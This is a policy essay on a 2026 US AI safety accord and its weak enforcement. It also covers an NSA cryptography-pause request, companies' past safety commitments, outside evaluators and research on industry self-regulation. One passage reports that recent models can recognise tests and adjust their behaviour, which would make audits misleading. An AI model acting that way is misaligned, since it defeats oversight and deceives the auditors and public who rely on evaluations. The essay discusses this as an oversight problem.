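Stan notes that the accord contains no penalties and no timeline. A company that still had no auditor after a year could say it was looking for one. The closest thing to a deadline is a general commitment to processes that resolve problems promptly.

The accord sets no standard for auditors. Each company chooses its own evaluator, and the quoted text does not define "independent" or guarantee the evaluator any particular access to models or staff. One company could give an experienced team months with an unrestricted model while another gave a consultancy a week to review documents, and both could say they had complied. In financial auditing, by contrast, an outside body decides what an auditor must examine and who may do the work.

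The accord gives no outsider the power to stop a release. An auditor who finds a serious fault reports it to the board committee, which must ensure that the company fixes it, but the company may keep selling the model in the meantime. The accord also has no provision on the speed of development, even though executives had been suggesting that the industry slow down or risk losing control of the technology. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, the most prominent advocate of a slowdown, still signed it.

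The signatories expect the four layers to give the public "confidence that the technology is operating as intended". But the text does not commit them to publishing the audits or showing them to the government, so the public would have to trust that a committee it cannot question had read them.

Under the accord, the companies will meet regularly to update safety standards as models improve. They acknowledge that it "may make sense" to write the controls into law eventually, and say they are committed to them whether or not anyone requires them. The sentence about codification sets no date or condition, so a company could lobby against a law containing the same four layers without breaking its word.

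### What "morally binding" means

Trump told reporters the accord was "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. In the ordinary sense of that phrase, a company that broke the accord would be doing wrong, and others could criticize it for breaking its word. But nobody could get damages or a court order based on the accord alone.

*Newsweek* ridiculed the phrase "morally binding." *Newsweek Questions "Morally Binding" White House AI Accord* (2026) summarizes the magazine's argument that morality is perhaps the last word one associates with corporate boardrooms, and a poor way to regulate such a dangerous technology. This is unfair to some signatories, who were promising safety measures before any president asked them to. The argument works better as an objection to relying on companies' consciences, because they lose customers when they wait and a competitor does not.

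A public promise can also have some legal weight indirectly. American consumer-protection law forbids companies to deceive their customers, so a company that advertised audits it did not carry out might be liable. An official would still have to decide to bring the case.

Trump signed the accord, but all the commitments quoted from it are the companies'. They wanted freedom from restrictions, which he promised only in speeches. Earlier the same day, he said that the government would not limit the development of AI or support calls for "guardrails", according to Rugaber and colleagues. No evidence shows that the companies signed in exchange for this, but if they regard the two as connected, only their half of the bargain is in writing.

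### The Super Intelligence Force

At the signing, Trump said he would soon name someone to oversee the agreement. On Sunday 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" instead of a single overseer, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Three days earlier he had told Axios that he would name an AI czar within days.

Four officials lead the Super Intelligence Force: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief of research and technology; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Vance and Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). The four leaders answer to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

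Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, points out that the force has no statutory authority, budget or formal place in government. Trump created it with a post on Truth Social, his social media site. Congress has not defined its duties, so the force has no legal power of its own to demand an audit or question an executive under oath, and Trump or a successor could easily end it.

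The Force's members are still powerful because of their other jobs. Those jobs involve the intelligence agencies, the Pentagon's research budget and a consumer-protection regulator, all of which matter to an AI company. Ferguson's commission was already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic when he joined the Force. Putting such officials in one group under the president could help the government act consistently, but it could also make it easier for a company to settle several matters at once through one relationship.

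The Force's announced job is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations and the operators of critical infrastructure. As Stan describes it, this does not include checking whether the signatories have set up their four layers. Trump had spoken of about ten people who would watch over the accord, and he may have meant the Force, but the announcement does not give it that task. Little is publicly known about what the Force has done since October. It may have been active, since such coordination mostly happens in private, but there is no published evidence that anyone in government is monitoring the accord.

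### The request to pause cryptography research

The 2026 bargain in which companies were asked for the most may have had no public text. On 3 December the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic weeks earlier to stop their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and passwords secret. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes the report, which relied on people familiar with the matter. The agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that would coordinate closely with it. By 4 December neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied the request.

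Two days after that report, the companies published a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and they had told the American government first. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies now plan to switch to those standards earlier than they had intended, in the first half of 2027.

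According to the statement, the companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but it did not announce a pause. A company could have taken these steps whether it had agreed to the NSA's request or negotiated something milder, so the statement does not show whether the reported pause took place.

On 6 December, the news site Axios published a fuller account, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), which likened the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". The article, reposted on the forum LessWrong (interstice, 2026), dates the private talks between the administration and the AI companies to the summer. At least three companies, including Google to a lesser extent, had told the NSA and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they were progressing much faster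 than expected. They had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, and it is unclear whether all of them did.

The most surprising claim in the article, which interstice singles out, is that the NSA has privately "rejected or pulled back" some frontier models. The claim leaves unclear which models these were, what legal authority the agency used, and whether a company could have refused. If the claim is accurate, the NSA has been doing in private something close to the preclearance that the June order did not authorize. This could have been legal, because an agency can ask a company to hold a model back, and a company that depends on the government for licences and contracts has strong reasons to agree.

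The government's request about cryptography was more costly and specific than anything in the accord, probably because broken encryption would expose its own secrets.

### Speed, flexibility and China

On the day of the accord, Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*.

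The administration's best argument for these deals is speed. Congress can spend years on a bill, while models improve in months. The president got six competing companies to accept external audits about a week after the idea came up. The cryptography talks are a stronger example. Hardly anyone drafting a law in 2025 would have foreseen that AI companies would find weaknesses in encryption, and a public debate about what to do might have tipped off attackers. The accord was easier to reach quickly because the companies agreed to so little that was new.

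The companies' regular meetings are also meant to keep safety standards up to date, whereas a statute that prescribed particular tests could soon be obsolete. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord balances regulation with the freedom needed to innovate, including in safety. But the companies will be revising their own standards. A legislature can get much of the same flexibility by writing the duty into law and letting an agency update the tests after publishing a draft and giving outsiders a chance to object.

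The White House also argued in June that oversight of every new model would chill free speech and innovation. But its main reason for keeping demands light is competition with China. On the day of the accord, Trump described AI as a race with a winner and a loser and no "second place". If strict American rules let Chinese companies take the lead, the most capable models might come from developers over whom Washington has no influence. This concern is serious, but it justifies some concessions better than others. A 90-day review might well reduce a company's lead, but a requirement to publish the conclusions of a completed audit would hardly delay it.

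Competition with China can also justify stricter rules. According to the Axios article, intelligence officials feared China might steal the companies' cryptographic work, and the companies are responsible for their own security. A government that took the rivalry seriously could reasonably want to inspect that security itself.

Critics of the accord doubt that the companies have good enough incentives to police themselves. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the leading companies' intentions have to match the public interest, and that incidents like the recent hacking would have greater consequences as models improve. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

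Pascal's point about the race is more fundamental. A pledge without penalties does not reduce what a developer loses by falling behind a competitor, while a rule that delays every American developer equally removes most of that loss. Some would remain because Chinese developers could still go ahead, and how much that matters depends on how close behind they are.

Those involved in the accord disagree about its purpose. Amodei called it only "a start" and told reporters that the mechanism for addressing the risks was still under discussion. Basu reported that Sacks treated the matter as settled. If Sacks's view prevails in the White House, the companies may never have to decide whether to support a law.

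## Have AI companies kept their promises to governments?

The September 2026 accord is too new to judge, but most of its signatories had made earlier safety commitments to governments and, as far as outsiders can tell, kept many of them. Their record is weakest on promises that are hard to check, and some companies have loosened their own safety policies when following them became expensive.

### The 2023 White House commitments

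In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined them in September, and Apple in July 2024. Of the six companies that later signed Trump's accord, all but xAI had made these commitments. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, independent experts would carry out part of the safety testing. But as O'Brien and Miller reported at the time, the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

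Two years later, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked what the sixteen companies had done. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on the wording of the original document. Two of them separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 decisions, and the whole team settled the rest. A company got a point only if it had itself published evidence by 31 December 2024, so leaks and press reports counted neither for nor against it.

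The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple, which had signed a year after most of the others, came last with 13 per cent.

| Commitment | What the companies promised, in brief | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Test models internally and externally for dangers such as help with weapons or hacking | 35% |
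| Information sharing | Tell governments and other companies about risks | 53% |
| Model weight security | Protect unreleased weights from theft, including by insiders | 17% or 23% |
| Third-party reporting | Reward outsiders who find flaws | 34% |
| Content provenance | Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | Publish what models can and cannot do, and the results of safety tests | 64% |
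| Research on societal risks | Support safety teams, privacy and the protection of children | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | Help with problems such as climate change and cancer, and with training workers | 35% |

Companies scored lowest on their commitment to secure model weights. The paper gives the score as 17 per cent in one place and 23 per cent in another, because Palantir has full marks in the tables and zero in the text, but it is the lowest either way. Meta and Nvidia, which both signed the 2026 accord, scored zero. Anthropic is the only company the text describes as having a programme to detect insider threats.

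The results on testing are nearly as worrying. Only seven of the sixteen companies had published enough to show that they tested their main model internally, and only OpenAI and Anthropic had covered all the risks listed in the commitment. These two were also the only companies to get the point for sharing information with the government, which they earned by signing memoranda of understanding that gave the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models. Specific agreements between a company and an agency therefore led to information sharing that the general pledge mostly had not.

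### How far to trust the scores

The study's most important limit is that it measures only what companies disclose. The companies promised to publish what they were doing only in the commitment on public reporting. A company that protected its model weights well but published nothing about how would score zero on weight security, and it might have good reason to keep quiet, since details of its defences could help a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that each of the three security indicators had been met by at least one company, so the others could probably have disclosed something without much danger.

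Other features of the scoring make the companies look better than they were. Half of them got the points for content provenance automatically because they had no audio or image models. All sixteen got a point for belonging to an information-sharing forum because they had joined the same government-run consortium. Companies also got credit for a positive step even when they did something else that worked against it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms hides some abuse from detection.

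The overall percentages are also a poor measure of how dangerous a company's conduct was. All 30 indicators count equally, so supporting education for workers counts as much as testing a model before release. Anthropic scored zero on addressing society's greatest challenges and full marks on testing, which is surely better than the reverse. The average of 53 per cent is best read as the share of promises for which the public had some evidence, not the share the companies kept.

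The study also doesn't show whether the promises changed what companies did. The first seven signatories scored 69 per cent on average, and the eight that joined in September scored 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories scored higher because the commitments better matched their existing business practices, in which case those companies were mostly promising to do what they already did.

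The wording of the commitments made it easy for companies to claim success. The July 2023 version applied only to models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", so a company slightly behind the leaders could release a new model that it did not cover. Meta said it had fulfilled the promise to share information by publishing material about its models, while the researchers looked for information that went beyond public disclosure. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists the commitments among the building blocks of a national safety system, on the grounds that frontier developers "have already adopted" them, though signing the commitments does not show that a company kept them. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments define what counts as completion and require a public report, perhaps after six months, but the accord does neither.

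### Limits that companies set for themselves

In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They included xAI, France's Mistral AI, South Korea's Samsung and China's Zhipu as well as the largest American developers. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework was to identify the point at which a severe risk would become intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below that point, a promise that neither the 2023 commitments nor the accord contains.

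Compliance was uneven. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks by December 2025, including ten of the original sixteen signatories to the Seoul commitments. xAI published a draft in time for the Paris summit and promised a final version within three months, but didn't publish it until August. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model and published its first safety report on it weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promise to be open about its testing. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments. Nobody could settle the dispute, because the commitments set no deadline for reporting on a particular model.

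The companies also kept the right to rewrite their frameworks. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which governs how it tests for and guards against severe risks. The new version allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

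Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Since 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause training more powerful models if it did not have adequate safeguards ready. The third version dropped that unilateral commitment. It separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and replaces some firm requirements with public goals. Anthropic also promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models and to have outsiders review some of those reports.

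Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that it would not help anyone if the company stopped training models while its competitors raced ahead. Anthropic argued that a pause by one careful developer could let the least careful ones set the pace. It added that the science of testing had not produced the clear thresholds the company had hoped for, and that one company might be unable to achieve the strongest safeguards without government help.

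Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, welcomed the emphasis on public risk reports. But he saw the change as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. He also warned that without clear thresholds, danger could rise gradually without setting off an alarm. Other critics objected that Anthropic had dropped the promise just as it was becoming hard to keep.

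Anthropic's argument about what would make the world safer is reasonable and may be right. It is also a reason not to rely on such promises, because competition was just as foreseeable in 2023. A commitment to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, which is also when the company has the best reasons to revise it. The Seoul commitments let each company choose its own thresholds and safeguards, so a company could loosen its policy without clearly breaking its word to any government.

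### Letting outsiders in

The accord's promise of external audits addresses part of this problem. On 3 December, members of the Super Intelligence Force met the six signatories and agreed on deadlines missing from the accord. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls in place. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies also "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

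The meeting suggests that someone in government is following up on the accord. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company can therefore meet the first deadline by signing a contract. A month earlier, in *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) had described a "giant loophole" in the deal and asked who audits the auditors. Desai's company sells accredited AI assessments and would profit from stricter requirements, but that doesn't invalidate the question.

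Two signatories had already given outsiders access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR researchers got company laptops, office space and internal tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR will publish its findings. Anthropic cannot veto a report, but it can require METR to remove certain categories of information, such as customer data and details of how Anthropic builds its models. METR may then tell readers whether it thinks the removal was justified.

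The accord does not deserve credit for this arrangement. Anthropic mentions it, but puts it second to the company's own September pledge of stronger outside assessment. Anthropic had also been working with METR for a year on reviews of its risk reports.

Anthropic compared the METR team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. But bank examiners work for a government agency that can order a bank to change its practices, and the bank cannot make them leave. METR is there at Anthropic's invitation and can only publish its findings.

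Two publications of 5 November show what such access can achieve. In the first, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for AI that automates research. The publication of such an unwelcome finding suggests that Anthropic did not control the evaluation.

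The second, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is less encouraging. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers speed up. That is a plausible, safety-minded reason, but the redactions mean that readers have to trust METR where they previously had to trust Anthropic. The assessment's terms let Anthropic redact anything non-public, which covers more than the categories it announced in October, and it is unclear whether the October terms applied.

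In mid-November, OpenAI announced a similar scheme in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, four organizations that test AI models or study how they work. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. The announcement came seven weeks after the accord, but the timing alone does not show that the accord led to it.

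These arrangements give outsiders a much better chance of noticing a broken promise than they had in 2023. But the evaluators best placed to notice one have access only as long as the company allows it. After several critical reports, a company could narrow the agreement's scope or let it lapse, and no government would have grounds to object.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry tried something similar a generation earlier, and economists have since measured the results. In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The industry's reputation collapsed, and American companies expected much stricter laws. In 1989 their trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, made a programme called Responsible Care a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes of practice on matters such as pollution prevention,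 plant safety and informing people who lived near their plants. They reported their own progress to the association, which at the time neither required outside audits nor penalized companies that fell behind.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation without Sanctions*, examined whether members became cleaner. They used data from 1987 to 1996 in the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database in which factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. They weighted each chemical by toxicity and compared each factory's emissions with the amount expected for its size and industry. Adjusting for size matters because members tended to be large companies, which pollute more because they produce more.

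Companies were more likely to take part if they had higher emissions for their size or worked in dirtier parts of the industry. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a company can benefit from the group's reputation while leaving the expensive work to others.

Companies that expected trouble may have been the keenest to join, so comparing members with non-members cannot by itself show that the programme caused the difference. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, which followed 1,759 plants owned by 793 firms from 1988 to 2001. They predicted each plant's participation from the characteristics of its owner's other plants, and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted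 pollution by about 16 per cent. The correction depends on disputable assumptions, but the result points in the same direction as the earlier study's.

The same two economists found a much better result for accidents, which they estimated the programme had reduced by more than half. The difference makes sense because an explosion injures a company's own workers, stops production and appears on the evening news, whereas gradually cutting emissions costs money and few people notice if it does not happen. Self-regulation seems to have worked where failure was visible and expensive for the company. By that reasoning, AI companies will probably keep promises that protect their own products and secrets more reliably than promises that mostly benefit other people.

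### When self-policing is real

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, asked which American industrial facilities improved their compliance after promising to police themselves while inspectors were also watching. The Environmental Protection Agency reduces or waives penalties for companies that find their own violations, report them promptly and correct them, so a company that takes up the offer is in effect promising to monitor itself. The study covered facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003.

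Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. Those with poor compliance records were less likely to do so, which suggests that self-policing works worst for the companies that most need to change. Facilities that volunteered without an explicit threat of sanctions also did better than those that acted under one. Short and Toffel argue that this is because threatened companies make commitments to get the regulator to go away, while steady inspection supports managers who already want to comply.

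A leader who presses a few executives to sign a personalized bargain is closer to making a threat than to carrying out steady inspections. Inspectors who visit every factory in an industry are applying a rule, and managers know they will return whatever the company has told a politician. If the American facilities are any guide, signatures obtained under pressure will produce less real change, even when the leader is sincere. The accord may be a mixed case, since Zuckerberg reportedly drafted it and no source describes a threat.

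Both lines of research support outside surveillance, but Short and Toffel's evidence is stronger. King and Lenox found poor results in a programme with almost no outside surveillance, but badly designed codes could also have produced those results. Short and Toffel measured differences in surveillance directly, although regulators do not choose at random which facilities to inspect, and closely watched facilities may differ from others in ways the data missed.

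### Why AI is harder to watch

The facilities Short and Toffel studied had promised to obey an existing law. Inspectors could enter the site, and a company that stopped policing itself still faced fines. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can add to conventional enforcement but cannot replace it. No such federal law backs the accord, so the environmental results probably overstate how well companies will keep it.

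The environmental researchers could also measure pollution, because the law makes factories report how many kilograms they emit of chemicals with known toxicity. Nobody has a comparable unit for the danger of an AI model. Krywko notes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are developing faster than the methods for evaluating them. If an audit takes six months, the company may have already replaced the model by the time the auditor reports, whereas an inspector can return to the same chemical plant for years.

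Recent models can recognize when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour, so an AI company may be honest with its auditor and still pass on misleading results. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that even full access to a model's weights and training records does not solve this problem. Volkswagen's diesel cars did something similar when their software detected an emissions test, but engineers had written that software on purpose and investigators could eventually find it.

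In some ways, though, AI companies should be easier to supervise. The chemical industry had hundreds of firms that few people could name, so individual firms could easily avoid notice. The accord has six signatories, all of them famous, and journalists report on their failures within days. A handful of inspectors could know each company well. But with so few companies, nobody will be able to repeat King and Lenox's statistical analysis for AI. If a pledge fails to prevent a rare catastrophe, the data may show no trend beforehand.

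The industry has considered a stronger form of self-regulation than Responsible Care. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, cites a CNN report that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed the idea in a July essay, using the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority as a model. That organization is private and funded by its members, but it can fine American stockbrokers or expel them from the business. It has this power because federal law requires most brokers to belong to such a body and a government commission supervises it. Without a similar law, an AI company that disliked a test result could leave the standards body.

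## Do favoured firms escape safety enforcement?

Economists have mostly found that regulators are more lenient with politically connected firms. In China, studies link this leniency to many more workplace deaths. In the United States, connected firms have paid smaller penalties, but there is less evidence that anyone was harmed as a result. None of this research covers AI, but it is the closest evidence on what may happen when a company is on good terms with the officials who would have to punish it for neglecting safety.

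A firm can escape enforcement in three ways. Inspectors may leave it alone, or officials may punish it lightly when they find a violation. The government may also write a weak rule, or exempt the firm from a strong one, which leaves nothing to enforce. Most researchers look for only one or two of these, so a finding of equal treatment at one stage does not rule out favouritism at another.

### Worker deaths in China

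A political connection could make a firm safer, because a former mayor may care more about workers than a career businessman, or more dangerous, because safety inspectors may hesitate to challenge someone so powerful. Fisman and Wang (2015), in *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, compared deaths at publicly traded Chinese companies from 2008 to 2013 in dangerous industries such as coal mining, chemicals, metals and construction. They counted a firm as connected if one of its top executives had been mayor or vice-mayor of the firm's home city, or had held a provincial or national post of at least that rank.

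Connected firms had 8.4 deaths a year per 100,000 employees, compared with 2.4 at unconnected firms. Connected firms were also larger and more often partly state-owned, which could explain some of the gap. After adjusting for these differences and for industry, province and year, Fisman and Wang still estimated that the death rate was about three times as high at connected firms. Among firms that gained or lost a connected executive during the period, the death rate was more than twice as high when they had one.

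Neglecting safety saves money quickly. For example, the Chinese government requires construction firms to set aside 2 per cent of project costs for safety. Politically connected firms had a return on assets 1.7 percentage points higher than that of comparable firms, although other kinds of favour may explain part of the difference.

The evidence that inspectors stayed away is weaker than the evidence on deaths. Firms did not have to disclose safety violations, so Fisman and Wang searched newspapers for reports of major ones. Among firms whose connections changed, and in years without a fatal accident, they found such reports for 4.6 per cent of the unconnected firms and none of the connected ones. A gap this large would arise about 11 per cent of the time even if regulators treated both groups alike. Connected firms may also be better at keeping violations out of the newspapers.

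The protection seems to have ended after a fatal accident. In years with such an accident, newspapers reported violations at about 16 per cent of firms in both groups. Over the 30 trading days after an accident, the shares of connected firms fell by about 8 per cent relative to those of unconnected firms, and their extra profits disappeared the following year. Many of the connected executives left, although most soon found senior jobs elsewhere. The favouritism apparently lay in letting connected firms avoid precautions, so someone who looked only at how the government responded to accidents would have missed it.

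Firms may have hidden some deaths, and connected firms were probably better able to do so, which would make the true gap larger. The gap was also about as wide for accidents that killed three or more people, which are harder to hide. Only 199 of the 1,475 yearly records include a death, so the comparisons within firms are based on fairly few accidents, which is a more serious limitation. Firms also choose whom to hire, and those that hired former mayors may already have been riskier.

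### When promotion depended on safety

In 2005, Chinese provinces began to adopt "no safety, no promotion" policies, which barred safety regulators and other local officials from promotion if too many workers died in their area. By mid-2014, 20 of the 31 provincial authorities had done so. In provinces that adopted such a policy during the study, the death rate fell by 86 per cent at connected firms and by 30 per cent at unconnected ones. Workplaces were becoming safer across China anyway, so the difference between the two figures is more informative than either alone. After adjusting for other factors, Fisman and Wang found almost no gap in death rates between connected and unconnected firms where the policies were in force.

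They explain the change with a model of an inspector's choice. In the model, a firm that neglects safety has a fatal accident with probability p in each of two periods, and has to comply after an accident. The chance of an accident over both periods is therefore p(2 − p). If the inspector loses D in career prospects when an accident happens, his expected loss from ignoring the firm is p(2 − p)D. He will never inspect a firm if he would lose more than that by inspecting it, and he loses more by inspecting a powerful firm because its managers can make trouble for him.

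Suppose, for illustration, that p is 0.1 and D is 10, so the inspector's expected loss is 1.9. If he loses 1 by inspecting an ordinary firm and 3 by inspecting a connected one, he has a reason to inspect the ordinary firm but will leave the connected one alone. If D doubles to 20, his expected loss rises to 3.8, and he has a reason to inspect the connected firm too. A change in officials' incentives can therefore suddenly lead them to inspect firms that nobody dared to inspect before.

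Provinces chose whether to adopt the policies, and those that depended more on coal were more likely to, so the comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment would be. Officials whose careers depend on the number of deaths also have a reason to hide some. And connected firms may have asked for other favours instead. In provinces with the policies, connected firms were about 15 percentage points less likely than unconnected firms to be fined for pollution, while elsewhere there was hardly any difference. This pattern became statistically uncertain when Fisman and Wang compared each firm only with itself over time.

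No comparable policy ties an American official's career to the safety of AI models. Designing one would be hard without an agreed measure of how dangerous a model is. The pollution result also suggests that companies might instead neglect whatever officials aren't measuring. Under Trump's June order, for example, they could satisfy officials on hacking and spend less on tests for biological weapons.

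### Coal mines under local control

If connections protect a firm, they should matter most when the firm's friends control enforcement. *Decentralization, Collusion, and Coal Mine Deaths* (Jia and Nie, 2017) examines China's coal mines during a period when this control changed hands. In March 1998 the central government handed its major mines to provincial governments, which also took over safety supervision and received the mines' taxes. In early 2001 the central government took supervision back.

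The most detailed figures come from an earlier draft, Jia and Nie (2011), *Decentralization, Collusion and Coalmine Deaths*, which covers 22 provinces from 1995 to 2005. Death rates rose while the provinces were in charge. Jia and Nie could not observe collusion directly, so they used the birthplace of the vice-governor responsible for safety as a proxy, assuming that officials find it easier to make illegal arrangements with people from their home province. Under provincial control, provinces with a native vice-governor had about 4 more deaths per million tonnes of coal than the others, when the average was 3.3.

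Native vice-governors made no detectable difference before 1998 or after 2001, which makes it less likely that they simply worked in more dangerous provinces or were worse at their jobs. But birthplace is an indirect measure, since an official may know local mine managers without taking bribes from them. There were only 22 provinces and three years of provincial control to study, and the results were only weakly significant under the economists' more cautious calculations. The draft claimed that decentralization increased death rates, but the published article says more carefully that it "is correlated with" higher rates.

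This study's most useful finding for AI is that the same local ties did no visible harm under central supervision but became dangerous when the local official took charge. By analogy, a chief executive's friendship with a president may not matter much if independent agencies decide on inspections and penalties, but it matters more if the president decides.

### Lighter penalties in the United States

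American regulators have wide discretion over whether to enforce the law. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court said that deciding not to enforce involves balancing priorities, which agencies are best placed to do, and courts have rarely reviewed such decisions since. Members of Congress can influence regulators informally, because they control agencies' budgets, hold hearings and can help an official's later career.

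*Political connections and SEC enforcement* (Correia, 2014) found that companies with long-term political connections, measured by campaign contributions and lobbying, were less likely to face enforcement by the Securities and Exchange Commission and paid lower penalties when they did. The commission polices companies' accounts and disclosures to investors. Money helped most when it went to politicians who could put pressure on the commission. According to the International Business Times, the study looked at companies that had corrected their published accounts between 1996 and 2006, and found that an extra $1 million in contributions over five years roughly halved the probability of prosecution. Comparing companies that had all made such corrections is sensible, but donors may have fared better because they had better lawyers or because their errors were more innocent.

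*Corporate Political Connections and Favorable Environmental Regulatory Enforcement* (Heitz, Wang and Wang, 2021) uses close elections to separate the effect of political connections from the choice to donate. The paper looks at congressional races from 1980 to 2010 with a margin below 5 per cent, and compares firms whose candidates mostly won with firms whose candidates mostly lost. Both groups had donated, and luck largely decided which of them gained connections in Congress. It then examines how the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) enforced the Clean Air Act against these firms the following year.

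The EPA investigated both groups equally often, but the firms with more winners received fewer and smaller penalties. If a firm's share of winners was 32 percentage points higher, its total penalties were about 4.4 per cent lower. This percentage is only a rough guide, because a typical firm paid no penalty in most years. The advantage was larger for firms connected to powerful politicians, such as members of the relevant committees, and for firms that mattered to their politician, for example because they were based in the politician's state.

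The connected firms did not pollute measurably more or less than the others, so cleaner operation does not explain their lighter penalties. A discount of a few per cent on a rare fine may be too small to change how a company runs its plants. The ties in this study were also weak. A corporate committee may give a candidate at most $5,000 per election, which creates much less familiarity than a chief executive gains by having lunch with the president and signing an accord with him.

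### Exemptions from the 2018 tariffs

A study of tariffs comes closer to the present American situation because it concerns executive branch decisions during President Trump's first administration. After imposing tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018, the administration let importers apply for exemptions for individual products. Exemptions were supposed to depend partly on whether the tariff would severely harm American interests and whether the importer could buy the product elsewhere.

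Fotak, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, examined 7,015 applications for tariff exemptions, of which the government approved 14.6 per cent. They measured firms' political connections by lobbying and campaign contributions in the 2016 election cycle, before firms could have known about the tariffs. A firm that had given substantially more to Republicans (one standard deviation) was 3.9 percentage points more likely to get an exemption, while one that had given substantially more to Democrats (also one standard deviation) was 3.4 points less likely. Both effects are large compared with the overall approval rate.

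The penalty for supporting Democrats is the most revealing result. If donations helped only by letting donors explain their problems to officials, giving to Democrats might have been useless, but it should not have hurt. Applications that met the stated criteria also did better. The study covers one administration, and donors may have differed from other firms in ways the economists did not measure, although the pattern held when they left out particular industries and states.

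The same economists found no connection between donations and exemptions from Trump's steel and aluminium tariffs. An inspector general, an official who audits an agency from within, oversaw the Commerce Department's running of that programme, while the exemptions for Chinese goods had no effective outside oversight. The two programmes differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that the same administration can behave differently under oversight. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, they concluded that federal institutions do not prevent an administration from using exemptions to reward supporters and punish opponents.

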